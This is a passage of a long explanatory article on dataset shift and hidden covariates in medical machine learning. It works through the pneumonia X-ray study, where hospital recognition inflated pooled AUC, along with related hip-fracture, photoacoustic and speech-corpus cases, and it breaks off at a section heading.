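# Hidden covariates and dataset shift: why machine learning models can be biased in deployment without anyone noticing

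## What are hidden covariates and dataset shift?

A machine learning model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can do well on new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data, but clearly worse on patients at another hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found such gaps between American hospital systems. They suggested that signs in the images of which hospital and department they came from might partly explain the gaps.

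Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data developers use to build and test a model and the data it is later applied to. Developers fit a predictive model to past cases whose outcomes they already know, and other people then apply it to cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. For example, a model may predict disease from the pixels of an X-ray, spam from the words of an email, or whether a household receives food stamps from the answers on a benefits form. A test score measures how well the model predicts cases like the ones in the test. If the new cases differ in a way that matters to the prediction, the model's accuracy on them may differ from that score.

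The *source population* is the one that supplied the training and test data, and the *target population* is the one in which people use the model. Both can come from the same hospital. If a hospital buys new scanners or changes its admission rules, its later patients can form a new target population for a model trained on its older records.

### Covariates, confounders and the meaning of "hidden"

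A *covariate* is any variable, other than the outcome, that describes a case or how its data were collected. A patient's age and the make of the scanner are both covariates. Medical statisticians often use the word more narrowly. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, lists it in its glossary as a synonym for "predictor" or "input". The wider sense is more useful for dataset shift, because the make of the scanner can affect an image even if nobody enters it into the model.

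A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome, which makes them correlated. Frailty is a plausible example. Frail people catch pneumonia more often, and staff more often X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different-looking image. So bedside images and pneumonia tend to occur together, although neither causes the other.

A *hidden covariate* is a variable that is related to the outcome but that the evaluation does not examine. It may be missing from the records, or it may be recorded but unchecked. For most of the portable X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the data that Zech and colleagues used included the department where staff took the image. If an evaluator reports only a single score for all those X-rays together, the department is still a hidden covariate, even though it is in the database and the model may be able to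 detect it.

### How evaluators measure performance

Developers usually do *internal validation*, which tests the model on cases from the source population that were held back from training. *External validation* tests it on cases from a different place, time or setting, and *local validation* is external validation at the particular site that intends to use the model. Mansmann and Ön (2025) write in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that internal validation checks for overfitting, in which a model has learned accidental quirks of its training cases, while external validation checks whether the model performs well outside the source population.

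A random split of one dataset cannot do the job of external validation. Researchers often call the two parts of such a split "independent", and Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to the label, since both parts come from the same source. (Readers who move between fields face a further trap. In machine learning papers "validation data" can also mean the cases that developers use to tune a model's settings before any final test.)

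*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual performance measures to a real external validation of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers had data on 5,909 patients who entered their studies between 1999 and 2012. The validation covered 894 women who entered between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the *prevalence* (the share of the population with the outcome) was 49%.

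Suppose doctors treat any probability of 10% or more as high risk. ADNEX classified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours as high risk, so its *sensitivity*, the share of cases that a model classifies as high risk, was 95%. It classified 296 of the 460 benign tumours as low risk, so its *specificity*, the share of non-cases that a model classifies as low risk, was 64%. The other 164 women with benign tumours received false alarms.

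A higher threshold would lower the sensitivity and raise the specificity. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written as AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. The study contained nearly 200,000 such pairs, and ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

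The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though every woman would then fall below the 10% threshold. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the disease. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well but understated their risk. Its probabilities added up to roughly 350 malignant tumours, but there were 434.

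### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The term "dataset shift" goes back to Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection of papers with a preface dated July 2008 that grew out of a workshop in 2006. Its definition needs a little notation. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(y) how common each outcome is, which for a disease is just the prevalence. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome among cases with inputs x, and it is what a predictive model tries to estimate. P(x|y) describes what the inputs look like among cases with a given outcome. The joint distribution P(x,y) contains all of this, and it splits in two ways:

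P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Dataset shift means that P(x,y) differs between source and target. The types of shift differ in which factor has moved.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. In the collection's opening chapter, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for a person whose habits stay the same, so a model that predicts the correct risks does not need to change. But many models are too simple to predict the correct risks everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship fits best where the source cases were dense, and may be far off where the target cases lie.

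In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, spam might make up more of this month's email than last month's, while the wording typical of spam and of legitimate messages stays the same. A message with a given wording is then more likely to be spam than before, and a filter that still uses the old proportion will underestimate that probability. The effect can be large. In the ADNEX data, 72% of the women classed as high-risk at the 10% threshold had a malignant tumour. At a clinic where only 5% of tumours were malignant, but tumours of each kind looked the same as before, sensitivity and specificity would not change. Among 1,000 women, however, there would be about 48 correct alarms and 339 false ones, so only 12% of the high-risk group would have cancer.

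In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs go with a different chance of the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of food stamps. American states set different eligibility rules, so two households with identical answers on a form may get different results in different states. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites the revision of the criteria for sepsis. The criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, so a patient in the same condition could get a different label after the revision.

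The type of shift determines which performance measure changes. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), when the inputs cause the outcome and P(x) shifts, calibration holds but the model's ability to tell cases from non-cases, measured by the AUC, changes. For example, after a successful smoking ban, people's habits are more alike, so it is harder to rank them. When the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and P(y) shifts, the AUC holds but calibration goes wrong. An evaluator who checks only one of these measures can therefore miss one of the two shifts.

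Papers use these names inconsistently, so the symbols are a better guide to which shift is meant. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to standardize the terms after finding half a dozen names for dataset shift, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors held P(y|x) fixed, but an earlier paper by one of the review's authors defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x). They called label shift "prior probability shift", as Storkey does. Usage has remained inconsistent since. In *Lecture 10* of a 2020 MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag uses "label shift" to mean that the labels have taken on a new meaning, which most other authors would call concept shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026)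 calls a change in P(y|x) "conditional shift".

### Shifts that come from an unobserved variable

The symbols show what has changed but not why, and the right fix can depend on why. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at its second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there and apply a standard correction for covariate shift, which gives some training cases more weight than others. Performance barely improves because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different numbers at each. The investigators should have recalibrated the measurements instead.

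Reddy and colleagues trace the usual types of shift to a change in an unobserved variable U and sort them by what U affects. An arrow means "influences".

- **U → Y → X.** A flu season (U) makes flu more common (Y), and flu causes fever (X). The season affects fever only through flu, so P(x|y) holds and the result is label shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends the label shift assumption for diagnosis on this ground, that diseases cause symptoms.
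- **U → X → Y.** The smoking ban (U) changes habits (X), which change the number of cancers (Y). The ban affects cancer only through habits, so P(y|x) holds and the result is covariate shift.
- **U → X and U → Y.** Frailty (U) changes both the look of the X-ray (X) and the chance of pneumonia (Y). U is now a confounder, and a change in its distribution between populations is *hidden confounding shift*.

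With a hidden confounder U, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change at once. Reddy and colleagues describe this as simultaneous label, covariate and concept shift, which is possible only because they define each type loosely, as a difference in the relevant distribution. Under the stricter definitions, covariate shift requires P(y|x) to stay fixed and concept shift requires it to change, so the two cannot occur together. In their account, the distribution of x and y among cases with the same value of U stays constant, but nobody can use this directly when U is not in the data.

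A harmless shift can easily become this kind. Storkey's smoking example is pure covariate shift only because Storkey sets confounders aside in a footnote. Butler and colleagues point out that age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status all confound the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers in the source population mostly worked in dusty trades and smokers in the target population mostly work in offices, the same smoking history carries a different risk in each population.

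The arithmetic is short. For a variable u that the model never receives,

P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

The risk among cases that look like x is an average of the risks at each value of u, weighted by how common that value is among those cases. A model that isn't given u can at best learn this average.

In an example with invented numbers, u is 1 for frail patients and 0 for everyone else. A patient whose X-ray shows a particular faint patch has pneumonia with probability 0.8 if frail and 0.2 if not. Among patients with such X-rays, 90% are frail at the source hospital and 10% are frail at the target hospital.

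Source: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Target: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The correct prediction for these patients has fallen from 0.74 to 0.26, even though x and the risks for frail and non-frail patients have not changed. But a model from the source hospital will still predict 0.74. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, then of every 100 such patients at the target hospital, they will treat 74 who do not have pneumonia. Internal validation would not have revealed this problem, because 74% of these patients at the source hospital had pneumonia and the model was perfectly calibrated there.

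The size of the error is the product of two differences: (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. The error is zero if either difference is zero, which happens when the unrecorded variable makes no difference to the risk among cases that look alike, or when it is equally common among those cases in both populations. Recording a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about the missing one, can also reduce the error. For example, a note that the patient could not stand for the X-ray would separate many of the frail patients from the others, and the model could then give the two groups different risks.

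Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) only for completeness, describing them as rarer than the simple types and, at the time, "impossible to solve". Fourteen years later, Butler and colleagues judge, without counting cases, that these joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Reddy and colleagues mainly prove theorems about training under hidden confounding shift, but they also report evidence of hidden confounding in widely used tabular datasets. For medicine, the later view seems more plausible, because a new hospital usually differs from the old one in its equipment or referral habits as well as its patients.

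### Three meanings of "bias"

The error of 0.48 is *systematic*, which is what statisticians usually mean by bias. It has the same direction every time the model makes a prediction for that patch at the target hospital. More data from the source hospital would make the estimate of 0.74 more precise but would not reduce the error.

*Random error* is the scatter that comes from having few cases. Collins and colleagues, in their article on evaluation, show this with a clinical trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, fitted a model of the risk of death to each sample, and tested each model on the patients it was fitted to. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model fitted to the whole trial. The small-sample scores were also too high on average, a systematic error caused by testing a model on its own training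 cases. Both errors shrank as the samples grew, but a larger sample does not shrink an error from dataset shift.

In public debate, "bias" more often refers to *unequal error between social groups*. The TRIPOD+AI glossary of Collins and colleagues defines the corresponding ideal, fairness, as a property of models that do not discriminate by attributes such as age, ethnicity, sex or socio-economic status. Unequal error and systematic error from a shift can occur separately. For example, a model may overstate everyone's risk by the same amount at a new hospital, or predict less accurately for one group in its own source population, without any shift.

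Hidden covariates and dataset shift occur together in the pneumonia example. At both hospitals, the model's figure of 0.74 is 6 percentage points too low for frail patients with the patch and 54 points too high for patients with the patch who are not frail. At the source hospital, only one in ten patients with the patch is not frail, so the errors cancel out on average. At the target hospital, nine in ten are not frail, so the errors no longer cancel out. People who are not frail tend to be younger, so most of the unnecessary treatment would probably go to younger patients, even though neither age nor frailty was among the model's inputs.

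## How can a hidden covariate raise a test score without a better model?

Pneumonia is much more common on some hospitals' X-rays than on others'. If developers pool X-rays from a hospital with a high rate and one with a low rate, a model can raise its test score by recognising which hospital an image came from, even if it gets no better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital. Zech and colleagues isolated this effect in 2018 and published enough counts to calculate how much of the score could come from the hospital alone.

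### The pneumonia study

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together. They split the patients at these two hospitals into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so no patient appeared in both training and test data. They kept all the Indiana images for external validation. The AUCs were as follows.

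| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The best-known result is in the bottom row. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.815 in Indiana. It scored just 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It ranked patients within each hospital about as well as the networks trained only on that hospital. An average of 0.805 and 0.733 can't be 0.931, so the pooled test must also measure something besides how well the network ranks patients within each hospital.

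The 0.931 was therefore misleading, and the fall to 0.815 in Indiana does not mean the network ranked patients worse there than in its own hospitals. Its Indiana score was slightly higher than its score within either hospital.

Zech and colleagues thought the network had adjusted its predictions to the prevalence at each hospital. To do that, it would have to recognise the hospital from the image, so they trained a separate network to test whether this was possible. It correctly identified over 99.9% of the test images from NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and 96% of those from Indiana (737 of 771). One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were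 each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Later work on public X-ray collections confirms that an image's source is easy to identify. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cropped images to a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, and a network could still identify which of two pairs of collections an image came from with 99.6% accuracy. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) distinguished four collections almost perfectly, even after restricting the images to a single view to remove one obvious difference.

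The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

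### Pooled AUC as an average over pairs of hospitals

Each pair that counts towards the AUC has one positive and one negative case, and in a pooled test set the two may come from different hospitals. (A tie counts as half.) If we sort the pairs by the hospital s of the positive case and the hospital t of the negative case, the AUC becomes a weighted average:

AUC = Σₛ Σₜ (share of positives from s) × (share of negatives from t) × AUCₛₜ

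Here AUCₛₜ is the probability that a random positive case from s gets a higher score than a random negative case from t. The equation always holds, because every pair belongs to exactly one combination of hospitals. Kallus and Zhou derived it in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) to study how risk scores rank people from different social groups. Sudjianto and Liu proved it again in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), with lending and fraud detection in mind. In their six-case example, the overall AUC is 0.89, although the scores within one of the two groups are no better than chance.

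In the pneumonia data, 14,515 of the 42,396 Mount Sinai X-rays and 1,353 of the 112,120 NIH X-rays were positive. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5% of the positives but only 20.1% of the negatives. A rule could ignore the image and give every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Share of all pairs | Result of the hospital-only rule |
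|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | correct |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | wrong |

The rule uses no information about anyone's lungs, yet its AUC is 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same rule on their test set. The small difference probably comes from the split, since their accuracy figures imply a prevalence of about 36% among the Mount Sinai test images.

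The network trained on both hospitals gained its advantage on pairs from different hospitals. With these weights, pairs from the same hospital contributed 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.20, to its AUC. To reach 0.931, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly. The same calculation gives 89% for the network trained on Mount Sinai alone and 79% for the one trained on NIH alone.

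The network would rank some of these pairs correctly from signs of pneumonia, since a perfect pneumonia detector would rank all of them correctly. Mount Sinai's patients may also have had more obvious disease. But the network ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly when both patients came from the same hospital, so it is unlikely to have reached 98% on pairs from different hospitals using signs of pneumonia alone.

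A pooled test can also hide missed cases. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold that classified 95% of the pneumonia X-rays as positive. At these thresholds, the network trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 71% on the pooled set, but 45% on Mount Sinai alone and 23% on NIH alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because NIH supplied less than a tenth of the pneumonia cases, so the network can miss many of them and still catch 95% overall. To reach 71% on the pooled set, it must have classified at least three quarters of the NIH negatives correctly. Its AUC on NIH was 0.733, so it almost certainly missed many NIH patients who had pneumonia.

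### The site-only baseline

Evaluators can calculate the AUC of a site-only rule from the counts alone, before anyone trains a model. For two sites it is

½ + ½ × (share of positives from the high-prevalence site − share of negatives from that site)

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a formula for any number of sources. They applied it to five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to detect depression, with 590 speakers in three languages. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52% across the collections. Knowing only which collection a speaker came from gave an AUC of 0.697.

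A model's AUC can exceed this baseline, and Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the baseline from a model's score to find its "real" skill. The baseline shows only that a shortcut is available. To test whether models used it, the researchers shuffled the depression labels among the speakers within each collection. This removed any link between voice and depression but left each collection's prevalence unchanged. With all five collections, models trained on the shuffled labels still scored 0.060 higher in pooled tests than in tests on a collection left out of training. With only the three Mandarin collections, whose prevalences were closer together, the difference was 0.003.

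In some datasets, the hidden covariate alone predicts the label better than the model does. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of 133 people who had walked over a pressure-sensitive walkway, about half of whom had Parkinson's disease. One site supplied only patients, another supplied only people without the disease, and a third supplied both. A model using 159 measurements of their walking had an AUC of 0.882, but predicting from the site alone gave 0.955. At the third site, which had 35 participants, the walking model's AUC was 0.668, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.836. This interval is too wide to tell whether the walking measurements help at all.

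Sifat and colleagues kept each participant's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. This stops a model from recognising individuals, but the model can still recognise sites, because new participants from the same sites show the same pattern.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare patients only with others from the same source. For this reason, *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) reports the AUC within each group of patients and then averages the results.

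### The engineered-prevalence experiment

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways, so the score of 0.931 alone doesn't prove that prevalence was responsible. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. Every dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The researchers also made pneumonia equally common in men and women. They trained a new network on each dataset and tested it on just under 4,000 held-out images with pneumonia divided the same way, and then on the Indiana images.

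| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

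The two-site formula gives the second column. For example, at prevalences of 9% and 1%, the high-prevalence hospital has 900 of the 1,000 positives and 9,100 of the 19,000 negatives, so the score is ½ + ½ × (0.900 − 0.479) = 0.71.

When prevalence was equal across the training hospitals, the network scored about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose, but the Indiana score did not.

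Hospital recognition alone could produce gains about as large as the internal ones, without any improvement in detecting pneumonia. Suppose a network ranks patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.739, the score from the balanced dataset, and also places every patient from the high-prevalence hospital above every patient from the other. Its pooled AUC would be about 0.83 if pneumonia prevalence were 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, and about 0.87 at 9.9% and 0.1%. The trained networks also scored 0.83 and 0.87, averaged over which hospital had the higher prevalence. Scores were higher when Mount Sinai had most of the cases, probably because most same-hospital pairs of a patient with pneumonia and one without then came from Mount Sinai, where networks also ranked patients better in the main study.

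Imbalance may have made the networks worse in Indiana, but this is less certain. All four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one there, but their intervals overlap widely. The published tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, not the Indiana scores with one another.

Polak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on speech. They dropped speakers until every collection had a prevalence of about 19%, and the AUC of predictions based only on the collection fell from 0.697 to 0.501. The gap between pooled tests and tests on a left-out collection fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for one type of speech feature and from 0.113 to −0.032 for another. Dropping a similar number of speakers without changing the prevalences had almost no effect, so the smaller sample did not cause these drops.

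To find out which patients the shortcut harms, Compton and colleagues trained models for nine labels on pairs of public chest X-ray collections and measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the condition at each hospital. In 47 of 108 settings (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, even though the test included that same hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the rest, who were patients without the condition where it was common and patients with it where it was rare.

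Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but it often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from using the hospital as a predictor.

### Why the hospital can be a correct clue at home and a wrong one elsewhere

Using the hospital to predict pneumonia is valid within the source population. Suppose that, at every hospital, a faint shadow is five times as common on X-rays with pneumonia as on those without. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. At Mount Sinai, the odds before seeing the shadow are 14,515 to 27,881, so a patient with the shadow has a 72% chance of pneumonia. At NIH, they are 1,353 to 110,767, so a patient with the same shadow has only a 6% chance.

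Both predictions are correct. A model that ignored the hospital would predict 36% for both patients and be wrong about both. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that a well-calibrated model has to learn a different disease rate for each group if prevalence differs between the groups. Ordinary training minimises prediction error on the source data, and learning these rates reduces that error.

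In Indiana, the shadow would mean a 5% chance of pneumonia, but the network never learned a rate for Indiana. If an Indiana image looks like a Mount Sinai image, because of the scanner or the way the hospital processes its files, the network may predict a chance close to 72%.

That error alone need not lower the AUC, because the same wrong starting rate for every Indiana patient could leave their ranking unchanged. Zech and colleagues saw large errors of this kind when they moved networks between the two main hospitals. The slope of observed risk against predicted risk, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

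The AUC falls for other reasons. A test at one hospital contains no pairs of patients from different hospitals, so ranking such pairs correctly can no longer raise the AUC. The ranking also gets worse if some Indiana images resemble Mount Sinai's for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, because the network then scores those patients too high. A network that can lower its training error by recognising the hospital may also learn less about the lungs.

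Even at Mount Sinai, recognising the hospital doesn't help a doctor decide which patients have pneumonia, because they are all at the same hospital. It can bring the predicted probabilities into line with the hospital's overall pneumonia rate, but the hospital could make that adjustment from its own records.

Some clues do carry over to new hospitals. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the study's researchers, points out that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A network that gives portable images a higher risk may therefore do well at other hospitals too, and an external test could miss this shortcut. The post shows an NIH image with possible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network ranked it above 97% of the dataset for pneumonia risk, but a map of how each region affected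 the score showed that the lower edges of the frame had raised it most and parts of the affected lung had lowered it. Such maps are only a rough guide to how a network reaches its output.

Newer models can still use hidden covariates to raise a test score. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large pretrained models for microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that supplied an image, and the centre was easier to predict from their output than the type of cancer. The speech models that Polak and colleagues tested in 2026 were also pretrained on large amounts of audio, and a simple classifier could use their output to identify the source collection at least 97.5% of the time.

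### Limits of the pneumonia study

The intervals for Indiana are wide because the data there contained only 39 positive X-rays. The score of the network trained on Mount Sinai alone fell from 0.802 to 0.756 in Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the interval ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so performance may have dropped seriously or not at all.

The labels came from radiologists' written reports. People labelled the Indiana reports by hand, while NIH and Mount Sinai used different automatic systems. The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tests the Mount Sinai system against 122 hand-labelled reports. The system identified 34 of the 41 reports that were positive for pneumonia and correctly rejected 74 of the other 81. It also counted a report as positive if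 the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect a different definition of the outcome, which would be concept shift, rather than a difference in how many patients were ill.

The patients also differed. At Mount Sinai, patients were 63 on average, and about 80% of the X-rays with a recorded type were portable. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, with an average age of 50. Zech and colleagues lacked the records to separate the effects of age, illness, equipment and labelling. These differences can't easily explain why the internal score rose in the engineered datasets, because each dataset drew half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. But they could explain part of any gap between those hospitals and Indiana.

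## Which hidden variables have models used, and how were they found?

Many hidden variables besides the hospital can improve a model's score. Researchers have found evidence of models using the scanner, signs of what a doctor suspected, and the wording of a test question. Such use is hard to prove, because an X-ray may contain enough information to identify the scanner even if the model's diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Some of the published evidence shows only that the information is present in the data.

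### Scanners and hospital routines in hip X-rays

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and fourteen about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

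They first tested what the images reveal. A network pre-trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict each variable from those numbers. All of them did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority of the order and 0.78 for the fracture itself. (The 1.00 is sometimes misreported. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, describe it as the scanner predicting fractures perfectly, but it measures how well the image predicts the scanner.)

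Most of these variables were also related to fractures. A model given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its predictions.

The researchers used matching to test whether the image model relied on such variables. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and selected about as many images without fractures from similar patients. A model that detects the fracture itself should still distinguish the two groups, but its AUC should fall towards 0.5 if it mostly detects the kind of patient who tends to have a fracture, or the way the hospital treats such patients.

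| Images without fractures matched on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that these variables were the main source of the model's predictions. They are probably right, but matching on all the variables at once can't show which hospital variable mattered. It can also remove real signs of disease. For example, if a visibly deformed leg leads a doctor to order an urgent X-ray, matching on urgency makes the patients with and without fractures look more alike. Matching also balances only recorded variables.

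Not all hip-fracture models had this weakness. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass. But the first model's network received images of only 299 by 299 pixels, which may be too coarse to show a fine crack, and other clues improve a model's predictions more when it detects fractures poorly.

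A model can sensibly use a patient's age or a recent fall to predict a fracture, but the doctor already knows these things and may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the image model's output with the patient variables as if they were independent evidence. The simulated doctor's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together. The loss is small, but a doctor who doesn't know which variables the model has used can't correct for the double counting.

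### Recognising a device without relying on it

Researchers often start by testing whether they can predict a suspected variable from the input or from a model's internal features. The test takes little effort, and it can rule out the variable as a shortcut if a good enough classifier fails to predict it. A successful prediction is much weaker evidence that the model uses the variable, as an experiment with photoacoustic imaging shows.

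A photoacoustic imaging device sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. Doctors can use it to map blood and oxygen. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four devices of the same make and model. Each had its own fingerprint, made up of noise, differences in laser energy and faults such as broken sensors.

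The researchers then removed the artefacts that people could see from images of patients taken with two of the devices. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, it had an AUC of 0.98 when given all the light wavelengths.

Next, they trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the disease was correlated with the device in the training data. In one version the correlation was −0.5. If each device were used for half the patients, and half of all patients were ill, that would mean 75% of the patients on one device were ill and 25% on the other.

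A network trained on these data did well on test sets with the same correlation or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed the correlation in the test sets. It also tended to diagnose disease in images from one device and health in images from the other. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well on every test set, although its images carried the same fingerprints. When the device predicted the disease perfectly in training, the network's diagnosis depended entirely on the device.

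So the device was detectable in every case, but the diagnosis depended on it only when it helped in training. Varying the correlation between device and illness in the test set reveals this dependence, if someone has recorded which device was used and each device has enough ill and healthy patients. The researchers created these correlations on purpose, so we can't infer from this experiment how common they are in real photoacoustic data.

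Tests on internal features can also raise false alarms. Cajas and colleagues ran twelve shortcut detectors on artificial features that did not differ between groups, and three of the detectors flagged a shortcut every time. On features from chest X-ray networks, between six and eight of thirteen detectors flagged the patient's sex, depending on the network. With the three unreliable detectors excluded, three to five of the remaining ten did. Even a correct alarm would only mean that the features contain information about sex.

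### Traces of a doctor's judgement

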